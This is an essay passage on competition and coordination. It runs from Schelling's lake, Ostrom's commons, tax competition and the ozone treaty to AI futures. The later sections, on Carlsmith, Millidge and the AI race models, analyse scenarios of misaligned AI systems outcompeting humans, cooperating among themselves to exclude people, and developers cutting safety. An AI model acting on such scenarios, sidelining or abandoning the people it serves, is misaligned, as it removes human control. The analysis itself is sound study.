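Schelling also noticed that such a group can be too large. Suppose 700 farmers commit permanently to filtering. The remaining 300 now earn $700 each, the same as if they all joined, so they have no reason to form a pact of their own. The first group could get them to join only by threatening to disband.

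Some problems are worse than the lake in this respect. Schelling's example is whaling, where boats outside an agreement can catch the whales that its members spare. If there are enough outsiders, the members won't gain from their restraint, however many of them there are. Whether a partial agreement can work therefore depends partly on whether outsiders can undo its benefits.

### Next month's profits

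The farmers also have to share the lake next month. Suppose they all filter, and each will stop for good as soon as anyone else stops. A farmer who stops filtering earns $999 that month and nothing afterwards, compared with $700 every month if everyone keeps filtering.

Which is better depends on how much he cares about the future. Let d be what a dollar next month is worth to him as a fraction of a dollar now. Keeping the filter on is worth 700 + 700d + 700d² + ..., or 700/(1 − d). This is at least the 999 he would get by switching it off when d is at least 299/999, or about 0.3. A farmer who values next month's income at 30% or more of this month's should therefore keep his filter running, even without a king or court to make him. Almost any business that expects to survive would value next month's income that highly.

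But the others have to see him quit. If they take a year to notice, he collects the extra $299 twelve times before the punishment starts, and he is deterred only if he values each month at least about 90% as much as the one before. Schelling observed that people may be unable to reveal some choices, such as whether they foul a public pond, even if they want to.

Mike also has to believe the threat, which is hard in the lake example. One unfiltered farm costs each of the others $1 a month, but to punish its owner they would have to give up the $699 they are still earning. Mike may reasonably bet that they won't, and if he is right, the next farmer will make the same bet. If the farmers would in fact carry out the threat, a single broken filter could ruin everyone. A fine is better because it falls only on the offender.

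### Commons that their users govern

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how people share such resources in practice. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had managed pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation water for generations without a private owner and with little help from the state.

One was Törbel, a Swiss village whose residents formed an association in 1483 to regulate their shared alpine pasture. A rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows up the mountain in summer than he could feed through the winter. Cows are easy to count, and the local official who fined people for breaking the rule kept half of each fine, so he had a reason to look for violations.

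Another was the coastal fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishers were fighting over the best spots in the early 1970s. After about ten years of experiment they settled on a rota. Each September they drew lots for a list of named fishing sites, and every day each boat moved one site along, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. They needed no inspectors, because anyone who took another boat's site would meet the fisher whose turn it was there that morning, and that fisher had good reason to object.

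Ostrom drew eight "design principles" from the cases that had lasted:

- It is clear who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie.
- The rules suit local conditions, and what people take is in proportion to what they contribute.
- Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
- Monitors check on users, and are either users themselves or answer to them.
- Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
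- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government lets them make their own rules.
- Large systems consist of smaller ones, each with its own rules.

The fourth and fifth principles address the problem with Mike. Neighbours will carry out a threat to impose a small fine for a first offence, but nobody quite believes they would wreck the whole lake. The failed commons Ostrom examined lacked most of the eight principles.

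Her cases refute the idea that people who share a resource must ruin it unless someone owns it or rules them. They can't show how often people succeed, because she chose many of them for having lasted. They were also fairly small, with 50 to 15,000 users, each within a single country.

Alexander's own evidence was the northern cod off Newfoundland, which fishers caught until the stock collapsed. Canada closed the fishery in 1992. In the FAQ he argued that strict quotas could have saved the cod if people had not resisted regulation. But Canada had been setting quotas since the 1970s, so the fishery already had an authority like the King of the Lake. Its scientists overestimated the number of fish, and its ministers were reluctant to cut catches when so many jobs depended on fishing.

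### Governments that compete on tax

The last of Alexander's ten examples is governments cutting taxes to attract business, and corporate tax rates have fallen for decades. Britain's main rate was 52% at the start of the 1980s and 19% by 2017. The United States cut its federal rate from 35% to 21% in 2018. Among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the average rate fell from about 32% in 2000 to below 24% two decades later.

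Corporate tax rates fell a long way, but few large countries came near zero. Revenue from the tax held up as a share of national income, partly because governments abolished exemptions while they cut rates. In 2023 Britain raised its main rate back up to 25%. Companies care about skilled workers, customers and courts as well as tax, so a country can charge more than its neighbours without losing all its companies.

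In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax rate of 15% for the largest multinational companies. The agreement includes a penalty for countries that charge less. Suppose a country taxes a company's €100 million of local profit at only 5%. The company's home country can then collect the missing €10 million. If it doesn't, other countries where the company operates can do so under a backstop called the undertaxed profits rule. Leaving aside some allowances, the company pays 15% anyway, so the low-tax country does better to collect the €10 million itself than to leave it to other governments.

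Ireland, long known for its 12.5% rate, now does. Its government expects the higher rate to raise €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

The United States objected to the backstop, which could have let foreign governments collect tax on American profits. As Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax* recounts, the Trump administration withdrew from the project in January 2025, and that May Congress proposed extra taxes on people and companies from countries that used the backstop. In June the G7 agreed in principle to exempt American companies, and Congress dropped the proposal. The wider group of countries adopted the exemption on 5 January 2026.

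American multinationals are now exempt from both the backstop and the charge that a home country would collect. They still owe any minimum tax that a country levies on profits earned within its borders, according to Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System And New Safe Harbors*. Other countries can apply for the same treatment, but only the United States had qualified when the package came out. Mondaq's *The New Pillar Two Framework* lists demanding conditions, including a headline tax rate of at least 20%.

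Tim Sarson, in *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump's exemption*, listed several ways in which all this could have killed the minimum tax, and concluded that countries had only just held it together. One was that low-tax countries might stop charging American companies the minimum. He thought the new rules had reduced that danger, but these countries still have an incentive to do it. If one lets an American company off, no other government can now collect the difference under the two rules, so a country can again gain by undercutting others.

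### Standards that rose and a treaty that held

Competition between governments can also push standards up. David Vogel, a political scientist, called this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). Federal law has long let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States. Carmakers did not want to lose so many customers, so they built cleaner cars, and other states later adopted California's limits. German carmakers that already sold cars in California had less reason than their French and Italian rivals to oppose strict limits in Europe.

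California's rule applied to cars sold in the state, wherever they were made. A company can't avoid a rule like this by moving its factory, as it could with a factory tax. It would have to give up its customers in that market. This is why a large, rich market can raise a standard by itself and a small one can't.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 solved a problem much more like the lake. Chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light, and each country's emissions harmed every other country. In the FAQ, Alexander complained that governments meet about global warming and nothing gets done, then named ozone as a problem of the same kind, although the ozone treaty was by then more than twenty years old and working.

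The treaty dealt with most of the difficulties that Mike raises. It could take effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it, so no country had to act alone. Members could not trade the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made staying out expensive. From the early 1990s, richer members paid poorer ones to switch. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

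Cheating did occur. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 were rising again. Researchers used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions dropped soon afterwards. The treaty would have been much weaker if nobody had been able to detect the gas from a distance.

Governments also had an easier problem than the farmers. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, pointed out in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the United States, by its own estimates, would gain far more than it spent even if it acted alone, mainly because fewer Americans would get skin cancer. The United States was like a company that owns 400 of the farms on the lake. Each filter costs the company $300 and saves it $400, so it will run all 400 filters whatever anyone else does. Manufacturers were also developing substitutes for the chemicals, which kept the cost down.

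### Ricón's other replies

Ricón thought Alexander was wrong to treat people as completely selfish, and suggested that 95% selfish would be closer. In the lake example, a farmer who keeps his filter gives up $299 and saves his neighbours $999. If he values a dollar of theirs at five cents, that saving is worth about $50 to him, so he still stops filtering. To keep the filter, he would have to value their dollar at about 30 cents. A little kindness helps much more when people use it to set up rules, as Ricón also recommended, than when they rely on it instead of rules.

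Ricón's best replies show that some of the examples aren't coordination failures. Corporate subsidies survive partly because the corporations and their employees want them, so not everyone would prefer to end them. Similarly, a sweatshop owner may pay badly because he doesn't care about his workers. Ricón also objected that real markets are never perfectly competitive, an argument that Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, made at greater length.

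He cited research that found no race to the bottom in air pollution among governments competing for business, but granted that there was some evidence of one in labour protection. This fairly corrects a sweeping claim, although he cited no research on tax rates, where Alexander's case is stronger.

He pointed out that most people play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with people they know, and that even real prisoners often cooperate. Such cooperation works well in small groups, but the sums above show how much harder it becomes with a thousand players. For the dollar auction, he suggested that somebody explain the rules before the bidding starts. That would save anyone who hadn't yet bid, but it wouldn't help two people already at 95 cents and a dollar.

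He was less convincing about the country of electric shocks. He imagined a family agreeing over dinner that the system was absurd and then quietly persuading their friends, but one informer could get them all killed. On arms races, he cited shrinking nuclear stockpiles and countries that live happily without armies. But according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, world military spending rose every year from 2015 to 2024.

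Alexander's argument about cancer holds whether or not cells make choices, because the cells that copy themselves fastest become more common either way. Ricón's reply, that cells don't choose and that a rational cell would not destroy the body it lives in, doesn't answer this argument. His explanation of early farming as a result of ignorance about diet and a taste for war has a similar problem, since a tribe that knew all about diet could still lose its land to more numerous neighbours.

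Ricón concluded that people are already overcoming most of the traps in the essay, and that the serious ones that remain are emulated minds and a badly designed superintelligence. He did not claim to have an answer to those.

### Why some traps were easier to escape

Understanding the problem was not enough. Cod fishers had heard the warnings, and finance ministers had known about tax competition for decades.

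Seeing what everyone else was doing was also not enough. Tax rates are public, but they kept falling until governments found a penalty that removed the gain from undercutting. People also had to be willing to impose the penalty. Törbel's fines and the Montreal Protocol's trade ban did little harm to those who imposed them, but farmers who all switch off their filters to punish Mike harm themselves too.

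The largest participant's size could help or hurt an agreement. The United States stood to gain from protecting the ozone layer whatever other countries did, so its size helped the treaty. It had much less to gain from the minimum tax and, unlike any herder in Törbel, was powerful enough to threaten those who tried to apply the rules, so it got an exemption.

The successful groups also had time to learn. Alanya's fishers spent about ten years adjusting their rota, and governments tightened the Montreal Protocol repeatedly after 1987 as the science improved. They could start with imperfect rules because the damage built up slowly and some of it could be undone. If the first serious failure were permanent, people would have to get the rules right before they had that experience.

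## Does competition eliminate every value it does not reward?

Alexander's boldest claim is that competition eventually removes every value that doesn't help a competitor win. This covers everything people care about, whereas the herders of Törbel and the countries behind the Montreal Protocol each had one resource to protect. Nobody can test the claim on a pasture or a fishery, because it concerns the very long run and minds that don't exist yet. Most of the argument about it has therefore been theoretical, starting with a paper about aliens written long before Alexander's essay.

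### The race to the stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) tried to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. Some astronomers had argued that only peaceful civilisations would last. Michael Papagiannis expected civilisations to hit the limits of growth, and thought that only those which gave up material goals would survive. Carl Sagan and William Newman thought that aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves with their weapons. Hanson also asked which kinds of civilisation would survive and spread, but reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

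In his model, spacecraft called seeds land at "oases" such as stars, build a colony there and launch more seeds. An oasis belongs to whoever arrives first. He assumes that colonists want different things, that each colony decides for itself, and that the process has gone on long enough for the fastest to pull ahead.

Suppose a colony launches N seeds and one in A survives the journey, so the colony founds N/A new colonies on average. If each hop covers distance x and takes time T from one landing to the next, the colonists advance at speed x/T. Hanson showed that the colonists at the very front must be those that maximize x/T while keeping N/A at 1 or more.

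This is because colonists can trade any safety margin for speed. If each colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in 100 survives, it founds ten new colonies. Another group could launch earlier, with only 200 seeds, and still found two. Its descendants would reach the next oases first and take them before the more cautious colonists arrived. A third group could then cut its margin further. The process stops only when each colony at the front founds just one more on average and loses all its other seeds.

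Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Colonists use whatever they can quickly turn into more seeds, then move on. Those who fall behind but keep their ancestors' preferences chase the front instead of settling to build something lasting.

The paper shows more about speed than about values. The model doesn't represent whether colonists enjoy themselves, so a colony that sang while it worked would be at no disadvantage if the singing took no time. The model also needs many generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts Hanson's short hops with long-range colonisation, in which a civilisation sends probes directly to very distant targets. That takes few generations, so competition among the colonists has much less chance to change what they want.

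Hanson left property rights and agreements between colonies for later work. In a book chapter on the same subject, Hanson (2008) wrote that our descendants' behaviour would depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. He observed that in nature, genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but little coordination occurs on any larger scale.

### The dream time and the digital future

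Hanson applied the argument to human life in *This Is the Dream Time* (2009), the blog post from which Alexander took the phrase. He argued that our distant ancestors lived close to subsistence, where a habit that did not help a family survive could kill it. He expected our distant descendants to live that way again. In between, people in rich countries can hold false beliefs, or have few children, and still live long and comfortable lives.

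He saw signs of how the period might end. Birth rates have fallen in rich countries, but some groups within them, such as the Hutterites, a religious farming community, still have large families and grow much faster than their neighbours. If such differences last, the groups that keep growing will eventually make up most of the population, whatever today's majority thinks of their way of life.

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two possible futures in which people can copy their minds into computers and edit them.

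In one scenario, these minds gradually outsource their thinking. A mind replaces its arithmetic skill with a better module bought from a supplier, then does the same with its other abilities. Each replacement makes it more productive. Eventually the economy consists of modules trading with one another, and no complete person remains to be conscious of anything.

In the other, minds give up fun. Bostrom suggested that humour, art, dancing and much conversation may have evolved partly as displays of intelligence and good health, because they are hard to do well without both. Minds that could prove their abilities more easily, for example by letting somebody inspect them, would no longer need such displays. Those that kept dancing because they enjoyed it would be spending effort on something that no longer helped them compete.

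Bostrom presented both as possibilities, not forecasts. He thought that if evolution did take this direction, only a singleton could reliably change it, for example by taxing beings that lack joy and subsidising the rest.

### How fast a costly value shrinks

Arithmetic partly determines how large a disadvantage a value must create before competition removes it. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, but one loves music, and its spending on music lowers its annual growth rate by c. After t years, its wealth is e^(−ct) times the other group's. This ratio falls to one half after ln 2/c years, or about 0.693/c.

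| Cost in annual growth | Time for relative size to halve | Time to fall to about a thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 6,931 years | 69,000 years |
| 0.1 percentage points | 693 years | 6,900 years |
| 1 percentage point | 69 years | 690 years |

Suppose a group earns 5% a year on its wealth and would otherwise reinvest all of it. If it spends 2% of that income on concerts, its wealth grows 0.1 percentage points more slowly each year. Over an eighty-year lifetime, it would fall by about 8% relative to its rivals, which few people would notice. But any permanent reduction in growth, however small, will eventually shrink the group's share of total wealth towards zero.

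However, a group with a small share need not be poor. If the rivals grow by 2% a year and the music lovers by 1.9%, then after 693 years the rivals are about a million times as rich as when they started, and the music lovers about half a million times. The music lovers have fallen far behind, but they can afford much more music than they could at the start.

The outcome is different if the two groups divide a fixed amount of land. The music lovers start with half of it, have a third after 693 years, and have less than a thousandth after 6,930 years. If each person needs a certain amount of land to live on, almost none of them are left by then. The same could happen in a growing economy if the richer group can seize what the poorer one owns, since a group with a thousand times the wealth can probably afford an army large enough to do it. Growth may also run out, because no economy can keep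 expanding by 2% a year on a finite supply of matter and energy. A falling share is therefore ruinous only if resources are fixed or rivals can take them.

The speed of growth also matters. Suppose a value uses up a hundredth of the growth its holders would otherwise have. Their relative size then halves in the time it takes the economy to double a hundred times. At 2% growth a year, that is about 3,500 years. Hanson has suggested that an economy of ems, the software copies of human brains that Alexander feared, might double every month or so, in which case the halving would take little more than eight years.

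All this assumes that children keep their parents' values and nobody changes sides. Christian monasteries have lasted some 1,700 years by recruiting, even though monks have no children. Suppose the music lovers' wealth grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly than their rivals', but each year 0.05% of the rivals take up music and bring their wealth with them. The music lovers' share then levels off at half of total wealth instead of dwindling to nothing. A value that slows growth can survive if it attracts enough people who don't yet hold it.

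### The reply that value is still here

In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2019) thought that readers of Alexander's essay were far too gloomy. He went through the essay's examples and observed that most turn out much better in real life. Kingdoms don't reliably expand until they break, coffee companies don't keep poisoning their customers, and scientists have joined forces against bad statistics.

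In his next post, *Perfect Competition*, Mowshowitz accepts as mathematically true that perfect competition would destroy everything except what competitors are competing over. But many good things remain, so he argues that competition must be imperfect.

Economists set strict conditions for perfect competition. Many buyers and sellers trade identical goods, anyone can enter or leave the market at no cost, everyone knows everything relevant, and goods move freely. The price then falls to the cost of producing one more unit, and a seller who spends anything on a private preference loses money. If any of these conditions fails, sellers may have some room to do as they like. When Mowshowitz searched for a real example of perfect competition, the top result was a farmers' market, which he had already chosen as his first example of highly imperfect competition.

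Mowshowitz also describes a worse case, super-perfect competition, in which firms cannot easily leave. Ride-hailing companies spent heavily to enter a market that each hoped to dominate later. When too many made the same bet, none could cover its costs. Alexander's dollar auction works the same way. Mowshowitz therefore accepts that competition can be ruinous in some places but denies that it is ruinous everywhere.

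He thought that extreme competition also undermines itself. If people have nothing to spare, they stop maintaining roads, raising children properly or defending good rules, because none of these brings benefits soon enough. The system then collapses at the next unexpected shock, and something less extreme takes its place. He also suggested, more speculatively, that people often sacrifice what they love to be seen doing it, since the sacrifice itself rarely makes them more efficient. He said he hadn't yet justified this.

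Mowshowitz is right that value survives, but we can infer little about the future from that. Alexander never claimed that competition was already perfect, and he named four things that limit it. People could also easily miss an 8% loss over a lifetime in a world with plenty of music.

The length of human history is better evidence. People have been competing for well over 100,000 years. Suppose a love of music had lowered its holders' growth rate by even 0.1 percentage points a year for all that time, and had passed only from parent to child. Their numbers relative to everyone else's would have halved every 693 years, or 144 times in 100,000 years, and nobody would love music now. A love of music must therefore slow growth by less than that, bring some advantage in return, or keep spreading to people whose parents lacked it.

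None of these protections is sure to last. Mowshowitz conceded that his optimism would not hold against artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across the board) or any other very strong process of optimisation. He also accepted that if technology became advanced but stopped changing, there might be no more shocks to break up bad systems. He called this a huge problem that needed more attention, but left it for another time. Alexander was most worried about these same circumstances, so the two agree on more than the titles of their essays suggest.

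### Alexander's second thoughts

Alexander returned to the subject in *The Goddess of Everything Else* (2015), a fable about the history of life. The Goddess of Cancer has made living things that want only to kill, consume, multiply and conquer. Her rival can't remove these urges, so she works through them. She persuades single cells to join into bodies, which can conquer far more than a lone cell could. Later she persuades animals to live in groups, and people to trade and build cities. Each time, creatures that cooperate defeat those that don't, and art and friendship come with the cooperation. In the end people travel to the stars, free of the drive to multiply.

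The fable is a more hopeful account of competition than the story of the rats, and most of it is good biology. Every animal descends from cells that once lived alone. Bodies and cities spread because they helped their members multiply. The ending breaks this pattern, because people who have lost the drive to multiply have no such advantage over people who still have it, and Alexander does not explain what would protect those who have lost it.

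In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Scott Alexander treated slack, or freedom from immediate competition, mostly as luck that would run out. In *Studies on Slack* (2020), he argued that it can also be useful. He imagined animals that can evolve an eye only in several steps, each of which uses up resources and brings no benefit until the last. Under constant harsh competition, any animal with a partial eye loses to its neighbours, so eyes never evolve. If competition eases for a while, animals with partial eyes can survive long enough to acquire the rest, and once they can see, they outcompete the others.

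A company that can afford research with no immediate payoff is in a similar position. Slack can therefore help a competitor win eventually, as long as the competition isn't always too intense. This allows some things that competition doesn't immediately reward to survive. It doesn't protect things that will never help a competitor win, such as music that makes no one more productive. Digital minds that copy themselves quickly would also leave little slack.

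### Competing now and spending later

Bostrom's dancers lose because they spend resources on dancing while their rivals invest. They could instead do exactly what their rivals do and start dancing once the competition is over.

Christiano's *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019) builds on this thought. The name comes from a mathematical argument about games like noughts and crosses, where an extra mark never hurts the player who made it. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any move, then pretend to be the second player and use that strategy. They can't both win, so the second player has no such strategy.

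Christiano applied this loosely to a contest between humans and AI systems that don't share their values. If humans control 99% of the world's resources at the start, they could use their own AI to copy whatever the other systems do to gain influence. Humans might then hope to end up with about 99% of the influence over the long-run future. Copying only preserves a group's share, so a group that starts with 1% should expect to finish with 1%. Christiano used the assumption largely to ask where it breaks down, and listed many ways it could. For example, AI with human values might be harder to build than AI with other values.

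The argument is strongest for space colonization. A probe that can build a colony at a distant star already carries an enormous amount of information, and an instruction to create happy lives later would add very little to its weight. If the instruction slowed the probe by one part in a million, then after ten billion light years the probe would be 10,000 light years behind its rivals. That is about a tenth of the width of our galaxy, and chance delays along the way might easily matter more.

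The race also has an end, because the universe is expanding and galaxies beyond a certain distance recede too fast for any ship to catch. Without that limit, even a tiny disadvantage in speed would eventually decide the outcome. As it is, patient colonists can claim what they can reach, then stop racing and use what they have. Colonists who always wanted happy lives would have no reason to keep racing, unlike Hanson's stragglers, who chase the front forever because they want nothing else.

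People who acted exactly like ruthless competitors for a million years might well become ruthless competitors, and it would take extraordinary self-control to avoid it. Computers can resist such changes better than living things can, because they can compare several copies of an instruction and correct errors. But this only helps if the instruction was right to begin with, and it stops the people who wrote it, or their descendants, from revising it if they change their minds for good reasons.

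### Carlsmith's locusts

In July 2025, the philosopher Carlsmith gave a talk in San Francisco called *Can Goodness Compete?* He began by setting aside the question of whether biological humans will be able to compete as workers, which he thought had an easy answer. With sufficiently advanced technology, he said, they won't be able to in almost any job.

Human values could survive competition even if human workers can't compete. If parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, but the parents direct it according to their values and the children benefit. Carlsmith imagined AI systems similarly earning money and winning conflicts on people's behalf, then handing over the proceeds for people to use as they liked. He admitted that this was a strange picture with many problems.

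Carlsmith then separated two problems that he thought Alexander's essay had not distinguished clearly enough. One is coordination failure, as in an arms race. He was fairly hopeful that better technology would help competitors escape it, since they would all like to stop. The other is that good values might be at a disadvantage even if nobody wastes anything.

His main example of this disadvantage is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A paper-clip maximiser wants resources in order to make paper clips, so it would sign an agreement to stop wasting them. But a locust wants the race itself, and would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Someone who wanted to live in that galaxy can't copy the strategy without destroying what they were competing for, and has nothing to offer the locust in exchange for stopping.

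A civilisation that expands 1% more slowly in every direction still reaches about 97% of the volume if nobody blocks it. Locusts that start nearby might get around it and take the galaxies ahead. Whether they could also take galaxies that someone already holds depends on whether attack or defence is easier in space. Carlsmith was surprised by how confident some people were about this. One commenter on the transcript put the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80%, and estimated that doing nothing about locusts would therefore lose roughly 20% of the future's expected value. The 80% is a guess, but the reasoning is sound, because a civilisation can fall behind and still keep what it has if a small garrison can hold a star system against a much larger attacker.

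Carlsmith gave several more ways in which copying the competition could fail:

- Decent agents may refuse to lie, steal or torture, even when it would help them win.
- They may have fragile biological humans to protect.
- They may spend effort on keeping their values stable, while their rivals don't mind what their successors want.
- Some values may be easier than others to persuade people of.
- Agents who stop to think may lose to those who don't, even if the latter are making a mistake by their own standards.

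Waiting until the race is over to act on a value helps least when the value is meant to limit what one does during the race. A competitor can put off enjoying music, but not refusing to torture prisoners.

Carlsmith acknowledged that he was choosing the rivals to suit the argument. Some of the values an agent could have are bound to make it more competitive than ours would, but it doesn't follow that anyone will build an agent with them. He still thought there was constant pressure toward such values, because agents that come to value power for its own sake may have a small advantage over those that want it for something else.

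He also questioned whether a world of locusts would be empty. Locusts would have to build spaceships and outwit one another, so they would probably be highly intelligent. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, they would be conscious too. He was more doubtful about pleasure, and he remarked, on beauty, that missiles are not that beautiful. By the end of the talk he regretted using the word "locust" because it makes it too easy to dismiss such beings as pests.

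Carlsmith proposed preventing some kinds of competition, at least by stopping anybody from creating agents of this sort. He acknowledged that this was uncomfortable, and compared it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. An authority able to prevent locusts everywhere could also prevent learning, experiment and dissent. He still concluded that the best futures would need a good deal of such control.

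### Millidge's case that competition made us kind

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, took a more favourable view of competition in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognisable Values?*, a keynote at a workshop in San Diego in December 2025. He was responding to Alexander, whose essay he called a foundational work on the subject. He asked how human values came to exist if harsh competition destroys all values, since humans evolved under that kind of competition.

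Millidge started with plankton. An enormous variety of them exist, even though they float in much the same water, live on the same sunlight and compete so fiercely that a single super-plankton might be expected to replace all the rest. He gave several reasons. An organism has limited energy and can't be good at everything, and each new species creates opportunities for others that feed on it or live alongside it.

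When a species becomes very common, its advantage also shrinks, because any species that evolves to exploit it has plenty to eat. Rare species meet fewer specialised enemies and recover. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. The calculation about music lovers leaves it out by assuming that a value puts its holders at the same disadvantage however few they are. If being rare brings an advantage, the value's decline can stop well short of extinction.

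Millidge's main argument was about cooperation. A group whose members help one another can defeat the same number of individuals who don't. But cheats can exploit such a group, so its members also need ways to detect and punish them. Millidge thought that affection and friendship evolved to support cooperation, and anger and envy to police it. Societies later turned these drives into ideas such as justice, duty and charity, and taught them to their children. On this account, competition produced our values, and they mostly drift, usually for the worse, when competitive pressure is weak.

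Millidge said that competition favors cooperative values only under certain conditions. No one can be more powerful than everyone else combined, or they would not need allies. Both sides must be able to gain from dealing with each other, communicate, and remember who cheated them. Cheating has to be possible, or nobody would need values that discourage it. Finally, thinking has to take effort. People follow rules like "do not steal" partly because they can't work out the consequences of every theft. A mind that could calculate the best time to betray an ally might cooperate for centuries without having values in the philosophical sense.

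AI systems meet some of these conditions better than people do. They could share thoughts directly, keep perfect records and inspect one another's code for signs of deceit. Millidge thought they might cooperate far more than humans ever have. Ancient empires stopped growing partly because a pharaoh had to send a general to conquer new land, and the general might seize power. An AI could send a copy of itself instead. Millidge suggested that many AI minds might join into much larger ones, as cells once joined into bodies, and accepted that this could lead back to a singleton. He hoped that a mind that grew by attracting others would need values that many of them could accept.

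The most serious objection appears in the comments under the transcript. One commenter could easily imagine a society of machines with trust, reputation and something like affection, but saw no good reason to expect it to include humans. The commenter added that companies also have reputations and keep agreements, yet a world containing only companies would be dead. Another noted that human cooperation developed among people of roughly similar power, and that how humans have treated other animals is not encouraging.

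Another commenter distinguished caring about a friend from finding the friendship useful. Someone who only finds it useful will betray the friend once it stops being useful. Evolution made people actually care about their friends, perhaps because our ancestors couldn't calculate well enough to manage without caring. A machine that can calculate well enough might never need to care.

In a reply that appears to be his, Millidge conceded much of this. He agreed that competition doesn't always produce goodness, and maintained only that it can and that it did in humans. He also allowed that cooperation among AI systems doesn't have to involve humans. In the talk, he had suggested that people might connect their brains directly to AI systems to keep up, and that developers should align as many systems as they can so that a well-behaved majority can restrain the rest. These proposals would help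 keep humans among the cooperators, but neither follows from competition itself.

### The premises that decide the matter

Alexander's claim holds if several conditions are met together. Acting on a value must put its holders at a disadvantage for as long as they compete, with no compensating benefit and no advantage from being rare. Holders must be unable to postpone acting on it, and too few newcomers can adopt it to replace the holders who are lost. The competition must be over resources that are fixed or that rivals can seize, and it must last long enough for the share of competitors who hold the value to halve many times. There must also be no one able to stop the competition.

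Nobody has shown that all these premises will hold, so "every value" is too strong. Competition could well remove some values and leave others. The values most at risk are those that constantly put their holders at a disadvantage and can't be postponed, such as a refusal to exploit the weak. A preference about what to do with distant galaxies is much safer, particularly if defence is easier than attack.

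Digital minds that copy and edit themselves would make several of the premises more plausible and could shorten the halvings from centuries to years. They could also store their values more reliably than any human family. This would protect good and bad values equally, so much depends on which values such minds have when they start to compete.

Whether humans would do well is a separate question that depends mainly on their power. Millidge's mechanism protects those whose help is worth having or whose resistance is worth avoiding. In Carlsmith's picture, AI systems compete on people's behalf, which protects humans only while those systems keep doing what people want. If people can neither contribute much nor enforce their claims, they could be excluded even from a world full of friendship and art.

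## Races between AI developers as games

Competition might take centuries to erode a value, but it could make a developer careless about safety before its next release. Carelessness is also easier to model, because the model needs only a few players who each decide how much safety to give up. Many models start from the prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), for example, defines each competing economy's payoff as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A disaster caused by a badly tested system does not reduce that payoff, so each economy always does better by cutting safety to go faster, and the dilemma follows from the choice of payoff. If a disaster would also hurt the developers, they may be playing a different game, and a remedy that works in one game can fail in another.

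### Trading safety for speed

The best-known model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), appeared a year before "Meditations on Moloch". In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. After that, only the winner's precautions matter. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

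The number µ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 0.1, a novice team that takes no precautions will beat an expert team that takes all of them, and if µ is 10, the more skilled team usually wins anyway.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who succeeds, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

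Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins one time in n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

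s = µ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

This holds when µ is less than en. Above that, every team takes full precautions.

With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, the formula gives s = 1/2 and a 50% chance of disaster. Each team wins half the time, and the winner's AI is safe half the time, so each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time, but its expected payoff would be 0.5. Both would prefer that, but either could then gain by trimming its precautions a little.

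If each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take bigger risks. The probability of disaster is 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), as long as µ is less than en − e + 1.

If every team knows every team's capability, the strongest team wins. It chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. It therefore takes more precautions the further ahead it is, and almost none if it is barely ahead. The probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is less than e, and Armstrong and his co-authors give longer formulas for larger values of µ.

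The table uses their formulas to change one thing at a time.

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Same, but enmity is 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Same as the first row, but with five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Same as the first row, but µ is 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, because a team that finds a rival's success acceptable has less reason to take risks to win. Armstrong and colleagues suggested lowering enmity by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. Merging would also reduce the number of teams.

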